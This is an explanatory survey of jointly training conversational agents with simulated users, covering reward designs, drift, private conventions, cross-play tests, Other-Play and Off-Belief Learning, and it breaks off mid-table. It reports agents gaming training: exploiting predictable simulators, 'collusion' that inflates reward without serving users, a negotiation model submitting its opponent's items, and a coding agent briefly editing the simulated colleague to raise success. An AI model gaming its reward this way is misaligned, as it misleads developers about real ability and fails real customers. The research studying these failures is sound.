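# Collusion and drift when AI agents and their simulated users are trained together

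## What does it mean to train an agent and its simulated user together?

A conversational agent is a language model that helps a person get something done by talking with them and calling tools such as a booking system. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an update makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. This takes thousands of conversations, far more than developers can ask of real customers, so a second model or a program, called the user simulator or simulated user, usually plays the customer. In most projects the simulator stays fixed while the agent learns. In joint training, developers update both the agent and the simulator from their conversations with each other, and each starts to adapt to the other's habits.

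Suppose an airline customer wants to move her Tuesday flight to Thursday. She has to land before 3 p.m. and will pay at most $100 extra. Her first message is "Hi, I need to change my flight." At that point, the agent's input is this message, the airline's rules on changes, and a list of tools for looking up and altering bookings. It doesn't include the deadline or the spending limit, so the agent can learn them only if it asks or the customer mentions them. When a simulator plays the customer, both facts are in a written instruction given only to the simulator.

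Many projects take conversations of this kind from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected outcome and gives the agent either full reward or none. The agent gets the reward if the right Thursday flight is in the database, whether or not the customer is happy.

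So the reward is also a rough stand-in. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, reports on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on τ-bench tasks but dropped the benchmark's requirement that the agent tell the user certain facts, such as how many items are in stock, because it hindered the agent in learning to use its tools. An agent could then earn full marks without answering the customer's question.

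When success can't be checked against a database, other models do the grading. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of two judge models that read the user's hidden goal and the whole conversation. The simulator can also do the grading, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), where it rates each reply before writing its next message. If a developer uses the simulator's ratings as the agent's reward, any change to the simulator also changes the grading.

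### Who learns, and when

A model's policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into its next step, either a message or a tool call. The agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers inside the model, written θ, and the simulator's policy depends on its own set, written φ. Training arrangements differ in whether they update θ, φ or both, and when.

When the simulator is frozen, training changes only θ. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the customer throughout and left the customer's messages out of the agent's learning signal, so the agent learned from its own words and tool calls and did not learn to imitate customers. A frozen simulator may have been trained extensively beforehand. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulator on human conversations, then froze it and trained an agent against it. *TRACER* (2026) describes the reverse setup, in which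 the simulator learns by reinforcement while the assistant stays fixed.

With alternating updates, the agent and its simulated user take turns learning. Liu and Lane (2017) gave an early example in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, using a restaurant-search system. They updated one side for 100 simulated dialogues while holding the other fixed, then switched, and repeated this until the results stabilized.

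In simultaneous updates, the agent and the simulated user both learn from the same conversations. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a health coach and a simulated client this way. In each round, the current coach and client produced a batch of branching dialogues, and both then learned from that batch. The paper calls the updates alternating, but the dialogues were generated before either side changed, so neither update could account for the other.

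The φ of a simulated user can be a set of explicit rules instead of neural network weights. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulator made partly of such rules, and a coding agent read the transcripts and rewrote the rules during training.

### Two objectives, one conversation

Write c for the task and d for the whole conversation. Each side has an average reward that its training tries to raise:

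J_agent(θ, φ) = E[ R_agent(c, d) ]

J_user(θ, φ) = E[ R_user(c, d) ]

E is the average over tasks and over the conversations that this agent and simulator produce together. The agent's training adjusts θ to raise the first quantity, and the simulator's training adjusts φ to raise the second. Both θ and φ appear in both lines because each conversation depends on both sides. Its probability is the product, over all turns, of the agent's probability of taking its step and the user's probability of giving its reply. In reinforcement learning terms, Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what situation follows from the agent's action. Phan and colleagues accordingly write the frozen case as J_agent(θ; φ̂), where the hat means that φ is fixed.

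Once φ does change, the agent's score can move for two reasons. For small updates,

change in J_agent ≈ (∂J_agent/∂θ) · Δθ + (∂J_agent/∂φ) · Δφ

The first term is the agent getting better with its current user. The second is the user becoming easier or harder to serve, which can raise the agent's score even if the agent has not improved. The second term is zero when the simulator is frozen. In joint training, the reward curve shows only the sum of the two terms, which is much of why these experiments are hard to interpret.

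Joint training also makes learning harder. Long and colleagues note that the coach's environment is "non-stationary" because the client it faces now differs from the one it learned from earlier. Liu and Lane trained the two sides in turns for this reason. During each cycle, the learning side faces a fixed partner, as ordinary reinforcement learning methods assume, but the learning problem still changes when the sides switch. Alternation makes the individual steps more reliable, but the behavior the pair eventually learns still depends on what the two rewards reinforce.

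### What the simulated user's reward pays for

With a shared reward, the agent and the simulated user both earn reward when the task succeeds. Liu and Lane rewarded the pair after every turn according to how much closer the agent's estimate of the user's goal had come to the real goal, and they adjusted both policies to raise the same objective, J. A shared reward encourages collusion because the pair can earn it by making the simulated user easier to serve.

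A separate reward trains the simulator toward its own goal, usually realism. Phan and colleagues scored their simulator partly on whether it showed a chosen human habit, such as gradually changing its requirements, in a natural way and at a sensible moment. *TRACER* compares whole simulated conversations with the human ones they are meant to resemble. Both projects kept the other side fixed while the simulator learned, but a developer could also use such a reward in joint training. The simulator may learn to score well on the chosen measure of realism while departing from real people in ways the measure leaves out.

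An opposed reward gives the simulator a higher score when the agent does badly. Long and colleagues reversed the coach's reward to make the simulated client's. A judge model scored the coach on empathy and two other skills, and the client's training favoured whichever remark led to worse coaching. An opposed reward encourages the simulator to play a user whom nobody could help, since impossible or incoherent demands make an agent fail as surely as realistic ones.

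In the formula above, a shared reward pushes the second term up and an opposed reward pushes it down. A separate reward does not determine whether the term is positive or negative.

### Why train the user at all?

Freezing the simulator looks safer, so the case for training it has to rest on what a frozen one cannot do.

One argument for joint training is that human conversations are scarce. They are expensive to collect, and a recording can't show how a customer would have answered a question the agent never asked. They also become outdated. Suh and colleagues built their main simulator from logs of people talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Google Research's *ConvApparel* points out that a useful simulator must also react plausibly to agents that behave quite differently from those in its data. Liu and Lane, who judged that a reliable simulator is often as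 hard to build as a good agent, started both from 1,612 recorded dialogues and then improved them by having them talk to each other. Joint training exposes the simulator to the new agent, but it adds no information about how people would treat that agent, so training has to rely on the reward instead.

Fixed simulators are also narrow. Most are assistant models instructed to play a customer, and they tend to be clear, patient and cooperative. On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues found that a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4–84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. An agent can learn to exploit a simulator's predictable behaviour. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared training against a simulator with nearly deterministic replies and against the same simulator with more random ones. Rewards rose faster with the predictable simulator,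 which the paper interprets as the agent learning phrasings that reliably drew favourable answers instead of gaining real competence. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained against a fixed simulator do poorly with new simulators and real users. They attribute this to simulator collapse, in which the model playing the user keeps largely to one way of behaving and the agent overfits to it. Simulated users are not always easier than real ones, though. When two models without assistant training played the user on the same τ-bench tasks, success rates were about 15 percentage points lower than with real users. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that their agents could do better with real people than with simulated ones, because people offered helpful guidance.

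The remaining argument is that an agent stops learning from a fixed simulator as it improves. Cai and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and a short calculation shows how it can happen. Zhao and colleagues let the agent attempt each task eight times, with a reward of 1 or 0, and graded each attempt against the average of its group. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each one equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. For a task that the agent completes half the time, this happens in fewer than one group in a hundred. At a success rate of 95%, it happens in about two in three. A simulated customer who becomes more demanding as the agent improves restores the differences in reward.

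Only this last argument is a reason to change the user during the agent's training. A better simulator, trained on human data and then frozen, also addresses the complaint about narrowness, and this is the approach Phan and colleagues chose. Even the last argument could be met with a set of harder frozen simulators, if someone can build them in advance.

### Conventions, drift and collusion

In co-adaptation, the agent and the simulated user each change in ways that earn reward because of how the other behaves. The developer wants some of these changes, such as the agent learning to ask about deadlines because customers have them. Problems arise when either side learns habits that depend on its particular training partner.

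Suppose the simulated customer objects whenever a fare is above her limit and otherwise does not mention money. The agent can then safely treat silence as consent. It would work just as well if the agent always asked and the customer always answered. Each is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and is useful only if both sides follow it. If a real customer is silent because she has not noticed the fare, an agent that treats silence as consent will book her a ticket she cannot afford.

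Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners can expose such habits. The cross-play gap is an agent's score with the partner it trained with (its self-play score) minus its score with a partner it did not train with (its cross-play score). *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gives a small example with frozen simulators. Two identical agents were trained, one with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, the agent trained with the smaller model scored 3.9 points higher than the other when that model played the customer, and 8.8 points lower when the larger model did. The cross-play gap, averaged over the two agents, was about 6.4 points. This result comes from 34 test tasks and one training run per agent, and which simulator made the better training partner also depended on when training stopped.

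Language drift occurs when a trained model's wording or meanings move away from human language. The simulated customer's opening message might shrink to "Thu 3 100", which the agent has learned to read but a newcomer couldn't understand. Collusion is joint behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving a real user. The simulated customer might recite her whole instruction in the first message, so the agent never has to learn to ask questions.

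Collusion in this sense doesn't require either model to have intent, a plan, or any representation of the other. Suppose some simulated customers happen to mention the deadline and the limit at the start, and those conversations succeed slightly more often. Under a shared reward, the training update makes such openings more common. The agent's questions then make less difference to the outcome, so the reward does little to reinforce them and they become rarer.

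Cai and colleagues recorded something close to it in a task where the agent writes a program from an incomplete description and a simulated colleague holds the missing details. Their coding agent changed a setting so that the simulated colleague volunteered details more often. A measure of success rose, while the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent then restored the old setting, although the success measure alone would have favored the new one. This was a single observation during a training run, without a controlled comparison, and the simulated colleague was a list of rules that could not have intentions.

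## What has joint training achieved?

In published experiments, an agent and a simulated user that learn together nearly always complete more tasks with each other than they did before training. This is some progress, because the first versions of both often performed very poorly. Some researchers also tested the agent with a partner it had not trained with, to separate its progress from the user's, and found that the gains were usually smaller.

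### Dialogue systems, 2017 to 2020

The early work used small neural networks and task-oriented dialogue, in which a user wants something specific, such as the phone number of a cheap Italian restaurant. In each project, the agent and the simulated user first learned to imitate recorded conversations and then improved through reinforcement learning on simulated ones.

Liu and Lane trained an agent and a simulated user by updating them in turns from a shared reward. After imitation learning alone, the pair completed 35.3% of their simulated dialogues. Completion rose to 50.6% when only the agent also learned by reinforcement, and to 64.7% when both did. Liu and Lane tested the agent only with simulated users, and left some randomness in the user's choices during testing, partly to stop the pair from "exploiting the game". Researchers in this field therefore recognised the risk of collusion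 from the start.

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent and a simulated user at the same time, and the two communicated only through sentences they generated. Reinforcement learning updated each side's dialogue policy, which chooses the next move. The modules that turned moves into sentences and back were trained beforehand on recorded data and stayed fixed. Both sides earned a reward for a completed task, but the user lost points for each request it failed to make, and the agent lost points for each request it left unanswered. The pair succeeded in 66.3% of dialogues, compared with 46.3% for a pair trained only by imitation.

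They also tried rewarding each side for success judged from that side's view alone. An agent could then succeed by meeting every wish it had heard, even if the user had withheld others. Results got worse because the two sides stopped helping each other. The agent asked for less information, and the user didn't repeat its wishes after a wrong offer.

*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) trained an agent and a simulated user together on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 conversations between people about trains, hotels, restaurants and other services. The two sides exchanged dialogue acts, which are coded messages such as "inform: food = Italian". The agent lost points for answering late, the user lost points for asking questions before it had stated all its requirements, and both shared a reward for finishing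 the task. Their success rate when talking to each other rose from 49.7% to 70.1%. Training both sides on the sum of all these rewards gave 66.6%, so rewarding each side for its own role seems to have helped.

### JOUST

Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, used a method they called JOUST to train an agent and a simulated user to read and write ordinary sentences in MultiWOZ conversations that could span several services. In pretraining, each side learned to reproduce the dialogue acts and wording of the person whose role it played. The agent also learned to keep a record of what the user wanted, while the simulated user kept a checklist of the parts of its goal it had not yet raised.

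The two then talked through goals from the training data. On each turn a model writes its dialogue act as a short sequence of tokens, a₁ to aₙ, and receives a reward r. The policy-gradient update moves the model's parameters in the direction

r · Σᵢ ∇ log p(aᵢ)

where p(aᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. A negative r makes the chosen act less likely. Both sides follow this rule, each with its own reward.

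In the best version, rewards came after every turn. The agent gained 2.5 points for correctly answering everything the user had asked and lost 5 for failing to. The simulated user gained a point for giving new information or answering the agent's question, and lost one for repeating itself. Tseng and colleagues compared this with a simpler shared reward, which both sides received for overall success, minus a small penalty for each turn.

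The pretrained pair succeeded in 58.0% of simulated dialogues. With turn-level rewards, success rose to 70.3% when only the agent learned and to 73.0% when both did. With the shared reward, the figures were 70.7% and 71.6%. Most of the improvement came from training the agent. Training the user as well added 2.7 points with turn-level rewards and 0.9 with the shared reward. Tseng and colleagues give no margin of error for these differences.

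Before reinforcement learning, the agent in their example transcripts kept asking a simulated traveller when it wanted to leave, and the traveller replied nine times that it wanted to arrive by 18:15. Afterwards the pair handled the same goal in a few turns, although the traveller now asked for two tickets, which its goal did not mention. Fourteen people compared finished dialogues from before and after this training. They judged the later simulated user more like a real person in 70.5% of comparisons, and preferred the later agent's handling of the task in 74.0%. The judges read the dialogues but never talked to the agent.

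### A different partner

Three of the four projects also tested an agent without its training partner. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for imitation alone and the one after it is for joint training.

| Study | Success with the training partner | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lane | 35.3% → 64.7% | not tested |
| Papangelis and colleagues | 46.3% → 66.3% | 81% → 95%, rule-based user, coded messages only |
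| Takanobu and colleagues | 49.7% → 70.1% | 84.2% → 87.7%, rule-based user |
| Tseng and colleagues | 58.0% → 73.0% | 66.7% → 73.5%, recorded human dialogues |

A simplified version of the agent, which never had to handle sentences, achieved the large outside gain in the second row. When Papangelis and colleagues had agents of that kind converse in generated language, the success rate was only 52.6%.

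The results of Takanobu and colleagues are the most informative because they tested each half of the pair separately. The agent improved by only 3.5 points with a rule-based user that had played no part in training, compared with 20.4 for the pair. The simulated user improved far more, from 51.7% to 83.7% with a rule-based agent. Training one side at a time showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning raised the original pair to 60.2% when applied only to the user, and to 51.1% when applied only to the agent. Much of the joint gain therefore came from the simulated user learning to state its needs properly. This wasn't collusion, since the skill also worked with an unfamiliar agent. But real customers do not go through the training, and the agent they would meet had improved only a little.

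The same researchers also ran a version of Liu and Lane's alternating method. The jointly trained pair's success rate rose by 15 points, to 64.6%. With the rule-based user, the agent succeeded 82.5% of the time, down from 84.2% before any reinforcement learning. That drop is small enough to be chance on 1,000 test goals, but the 15-point gain did not appear with the rule-based user.

JOUST did better on this count. For the outside test, Tseng and colleagues fed the agent the user's side of recorded MultiWOZ conversations that neither model had trained on, and a program checked whether the agent's replies offered the right places and answered the user's questions. The gain of 6.8 points therefore didn't come from a cooperative partner at test time. But a recording can't react to the agent, so if the agent asks an unexpected question, the next user line still answers whatever the original human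 agent said.

The recorded test also does not show that updating the user was necessary, since Tseng and colleagues did not report results on it for an agent trained against a frozen user. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with GPT-2 models and found 70.7% for agent-only training and 74.0% for joint training.

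In the JOUST experiments, the strongest practical argument for joint training comes from tests with scarce data. Tseng and colleagues withheld one service, such as hotels, from pretraining and then gave both models 300 conversations involving it, about a tenth of those available. After ordinary fine-tuning, the agent succeeded in 37.2% of recorded test conversations about the new service, averaged over five services. Joint reinforcement learning raised this to 44.1%. By talking to each other, the two models encountered situations missing from the small dataset. Their conversations covered 1,425 distinct combinations of user requirements, compared with 614 in the original 300. Developers launching a new service often have little data, so a gain of seven points without collecting more is useful.

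### Self-play that carried over to people

Unlike these projects, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) had people talk to the trained agent, in a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each type of item is worth a certain number of points to each player, and neither player can see the other's values. After chatting, each player privately submits the items they intend to take, and if the two lists don't add up to the whole collection, both score zero.

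The researchers varied how far the players' interests agreed. If X is a player's own points and Y the other player's, the reward is

R = X + λY

The game is fully cooperative when λ = 1. When λ = 0, each player cares only about their own points but still needs a deal, and when λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Because both players were the same model, every update changed both. Crowd workers, who were paid according to the points they scored, then played against versions from every second round in the cooperative and mixed (λ = 0) games.

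| Game | Self-play score | Score with people | Gain with people as a share of self-play gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 61% |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 76% |

This is the best evidence that gains from self-play can carry over to real people. The share is lower in the cooperative game partly because people were already helping the untrained model, for instance by suggesting what it should propose, so it had less room to improve. The best scores with people were close to the best self-play scores.

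Cooperative scores with people peaked and then began to fall before round ten. By the end of training, the model reached a deal in 91.0% of cooperative games with itself and 64.0% of those with people. Perfect play averages 15 points in this game, so a 64% agreement rate implies an average score of at most about 9.6, well below the 11.6 peak. Liao and colleagues attribute some of the failed deals to human error, such as workers not reading overly long messages to the end, but add that the model could be blamed for writing them.

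In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on games generated by GPT-4 before applying self-play. Between the second and third rounds of the mixed game, the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, but the self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer watching only self-play would have had little reason to stop.

The model mostly learned how to finish a game. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached agreement with itself in 6.8% of games and often invented items or broke the format for proposals. Across the rounds of the mixed game, scores with people rose overall, but not among games that ended in a deal. In the cooperative game, fine-tuning on GPT-4's successful games brought the score with people to 11.0, and self-play then added 0.7. Current models already follow rules far better than GPT-3.5 did, so their gains would probably be smaller than those in the table.

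In the competitive game, the model began to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it wanted for itself. When both copies do this, the two lists still add up, so the deal counts. The deal usually fails when the other player follows the instructions. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4 either. Few competitive games had produced a usable deal, and Liao and colleagues think the model learned this strategy because it was behind some of those deals.

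### A coding agent that edits the user

Cai and colleagues used a different approach in October 2026 with *EAU*, short for environment, agent and user. A coding agent, Claude Code in most of the experiments, rewrites the simulated user's rules and can also change the rewards, conversation length and some settings of the learning algorithm during training. It keeps notes on what worked and can restart a run that has gone wrong.

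The benchmark gains are large. On ColBench, the programming benchmark with the simulated colleague, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 60.0% of tasks by the stricter of two measures, compared with 43.9% for InfoPO, the best earlier method. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 42.6% to 53.3%. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer also has tools, the average rose from 18.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 21.5%, although InfoPO still did better on the retail tasks. Cai and colleagues did not match total compute across methods, and EAU could use up to five training runs per experiment in addition to the coding agent's work.

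The changing user's contribution is harder to determine. In a separate comparison on ColBench without the coding agent, the success rate was 20.0% after training with a language model as the user, 17.7% with a purely rule-based user, and 21.3% with an even mixture. With standard deviations of one to four points, the mixture's advantage over the language model could easily be noise. All three rates are far below 60%. A coding agent with only a general instruction to improve training, and without the rule-based user, reached 20.7%. EAU's specific tools and instructions therefore clearly mattered, but Cai and colleagues removed them only together with the rule-based user.

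The log of two ColBench runs also shows no clear benefit from editing the simulated user. When the coding agent let the simulated colleague reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the colleague gave away the reference solution, and the coding agent reversed the change. Adjusting how closely a question had to match a hidden fact made no difference beyond noise. The share of rule-based conversations stayed at one half throughout. The coding agent also repaired a faulty question counter that had left 41% of conversations deadlocked. Some of EAU's advantage may therefore come from fixing a broken training setup, which is valuable but not evidence for co-adaptation.

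Yu, Tomlin and colleagues train the simulated user as well as the agent, to remedy simulator collapse. Phan and colleagues keep their simulator frozen, but turn its private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on the agent's individual replies.

EAU has a safeguard that most of the early dialogue projects lacked. The coding agent could change almost anything about training but nothing about the evaluation. The test tasks, scoring rules and conversation limits stayed fixed, GPT-4o-mini played the user in every test, and the coding agent never saw test results. By default, a different model played the user in training, so an agent that had merely learned the habits of an obliging training partner would have gained little from them in the test. The test user was still a language model, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading the benchmark scores as evidence of reliable behaviour with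 real users.

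## Why do pairs trained together form conventions that outsiders do not share?

Two agents can each perform perfectly with their own training partner and still fail with each other. This can happen even when the reward is correct, if the task has several equally good solutions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game small enough to work out by hand.

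### The lever game

Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The players share no names or numbers for the levers, so they can distinguish them only by reward.

At the start of self-play, one player happens to favour one of the 1.0 levers slightly. The other player then scores slightly more often by pulling that lever, so training makes both pull it more, until they always do. Their self-play score is then 1.0, the highest possible. Another pair, trained separately, is just as likely to settle on any of the nine 1.0 levers. If the two pairs swap partners, the chance of a match is one in nine, and the average score is 0.11. The cross-play gap is therefore 0.89, even though each pair plays optimally with its own partner.

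Strangers can do much better than that. Suppose each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Their average payment is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This equals 0.11 at p = 0 and peaks at 0.9 when p = 1. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out without having met. A pair that practises together has no reason to use it, because any other lever gives them a higher reward.

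The advice assumes that the stranger reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the best reply to partners who learned by self-play is to guess among the other nine levers. But the 0.9 lever is the better choice if the stranger has more than about an 11% chance of pulling it. If q is that chance, the expected reward is 0.9q for pulling the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 for guessing.

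The airline conversation can contain the same kind of choice. Suppose the simulated customer writes "Thursday, by 3", and each extra turn lowers the pair's score by 0.1. One pair may settle on "by 3" meaning that the flight lands by 3 p.m., and another on it meaning that the flight leaves by then. Within each pair, the agent books the right flight at once and scores 1.0. With a customer from another training run, it has a 50% chance of guessing the right meaning and averages 0.5. An agent that asks "Do you need to land by 3, or leave by 3?" scores 0.9 with either customer. Guessing is better only if more than 90% of customers mean the same thing. In joint training, the agent's only customer always means the same thing, so the reward favours dropping the question.

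Most phrases, unlike unlabelled levers, have a usual meaning. They resemble the places that stand out to everyone in a strange city, which often let people who lose each other guess where to meet. A language model has learned many of these meanings before joint training starts, so fewer choices are arbitrary than in the lever game. Those that remain arise mainly where ordinary usage is ambiguous or where silence, message order or an unusual format could carry information.

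### Why competition is safer than cooperation

Self-play is known largely for producing superhuman players in chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this success depended on the games being competitive.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let π be a player's policy, ρ the opponent's policy, and J(π, ρ) the player's average score. The best score that the player can guarantee is

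v = max over π of [ min over ρ of J(π, ρ) ]

If self-play converges to an equilibrium, it finds a policy that guarantees a certain score against the strongest possible opponent. No other opponent is stronger, so the agent scores at least that much even against a person whose style it has never met. In Carroll and colleagues' illustration, an agent chooses a move that it expects to earn 3 points, and earns 7 when the human errs.

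In a cooperative game, both players want J to be high, and self-play finds a policy that works well with one particular ρ. Nothing limits how far the score can fall when ρ changes. In the cooperative version of the illustration, the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if the human plays well, but the human errs and the pair gets 1 point, the worst result available. Helping a customer is mostly cooperative, so self-play doesn't guarantee the agent a minimum score when its partner changes.

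### Overcooked, with imitated and real people

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a dish, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with roughly 16 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half. They trained a model to imitate human play on one half and used it as a practice partner for an agent. A second model, trained the same way on the other half, stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

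Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with an imitated human did much better. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the self-play agents' drop in score, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in also scored well above them.

Sixty online workers then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people watched or obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With every game included, p was 0.06. The direction of the result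 is believable, but the evidence from real players is weaker than that from the simulation.

The individual failures resemble the lever game. In one ring-shaped kitchen, cooks can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise equally well. The self-play agents usually expected one direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one and waited there for the human to deliver a soup while the human was filling the bottom pot.

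People also learned the agents' habits during the game and stepped out of their way, which the stand-in could not do. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the difference between agents was smaller with real players. If so, part of the self-play agents' score came from human effort that the score doesn't measure. An airline customer who calls once a year would have little chance to learn such habits.

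The imitations also fail to cover the full range of human play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) showed this by comparing how the two cooks divided the work in the original Overcooked recordings and in games played by models trained on human data. A test with an imitated person can therefore miss some of the partners an agent will meet.

### Other-Play: shuffle the labels

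Hu and colleagues proposed a change to self-play that makes many private conventions useless during training. Their method, Other-Play, looks for the pair of policies that maximizes

E_σ [ J(π_agent, σ(π_user)) ]

Here J is the shared average reward, and σ is a symmetry of the game, a relabelling of its situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. E_σ averages over all the symmetries, each equally likely. In the lever game, the symmetries are the shuffles of the nine 1.0 levers. If both players favour one of these levers, the shuffle moves the partner's choice to a random one of the nine, and the pair earns 0.11 on average. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing it still earns 0.9. To train this way, a developer gives each player its own random relabelling in every episode and otherwise runs ordinary self-play.

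The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They must play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, so good pairs give each one extra meaning. In one self-play convention, a hint of a certain colour meant "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the five colours in training stops the pair from giving each colour its own secret meaning.

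In Hanabi, agents trained with a standard self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. With Other-Play, the scores were 23.93 and 15.32. The researchers also tried training agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable. This raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores barely fell, so the private codes had given pairs almost no advantage over a more public strategy.

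Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and used up all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners from other runs of the same method, but that success did not carry over to people. The Other-Play agent also scored far lower with people than with other AI agents.

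Other-Play removes only the conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". No newcomer would guess this convention, but it treats all colours alike, so shuffling the colours does not remove it.

Several strategies can also be equally good without any relabelling that turns one into another. In Hanabi, for example, players can signal mainly by rank or mainly by colour. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play does not reliably choose between such strategies, so two training runs can still end up incompatible. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) found that Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that signalled by rank and 4.05 with one that signalled by colour. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that a fixed tie-breaking rule would solve the formal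 problem, but everyone would have to adopt the same arbitrary rule in advance, which is the kind of agreement the research was trying to avoid.

Someone also has to specify the symmetries, and ordinary conversation has few exact ones. A developer could safely shuffle the order in which flights appear on a list, which would stop the pair from using "the second one" as a code. Swapping the words "land" and "leave" would also disrupt a code, but it would teach the agent to ignore what those words mean to customers.

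### Off-Belief Learning: read the past literally

Off-Belief Learning controls how much an agent may infer from its partner's earlier moves. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, but inferring that it must also be playable depends on a convention. The method trains an agent to use the guaranteed information first, then adds inferences in a fixed order.

1. Start with a policy π₀ that moves at random, whatever it sees.
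2. Train a belief model to guess the hidden cards on the assumption that π₀ made all the earlier moves. Random moves reveal nothing about a player's intentions, so this leaves only the information that the rules guarantee.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. At each turn, draw a possible set of hidden cards from the belief model, try a move, simulate the partner's reply using π₁, and learn from the reward that follows.
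4. Put π₁ in the place of π₀ and repeat. The next policy reads earlier moves as those of a sensible player who shares useful facts.

If h is what a player has seen so far, the quantity that π₁ learns to maximize is

V(h) = E[ V_π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B_π₀(h)

B_π₀(h) gives the probability of each possible state s if π₀ had made the earlier moves, and V_π₁(s) is the average future reward if both players follow π₁ from there. Assuming π₀ for the past and π₁ for the future lets the agent ignore hidden meanings in old moves but still give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act well on them. For a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, there is exactly one π₁, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

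Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can switch on a light for free or remove a barrier for 5 points so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play pairs used the light as a code, with "on" meaning cat in some runs and dog in others, and mixed pairs scored +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With Off-Belief Learning, Alice removed the barrier and the pair earned 5 points, whichever training run Bob came from. (Each could also opt out for a small fixed payment.)

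In three-player Hanabi, the researchers compared the method with Other-Play and tested both with a bot trained to imitate humans from 113,900 games on an online board game site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the cloned bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
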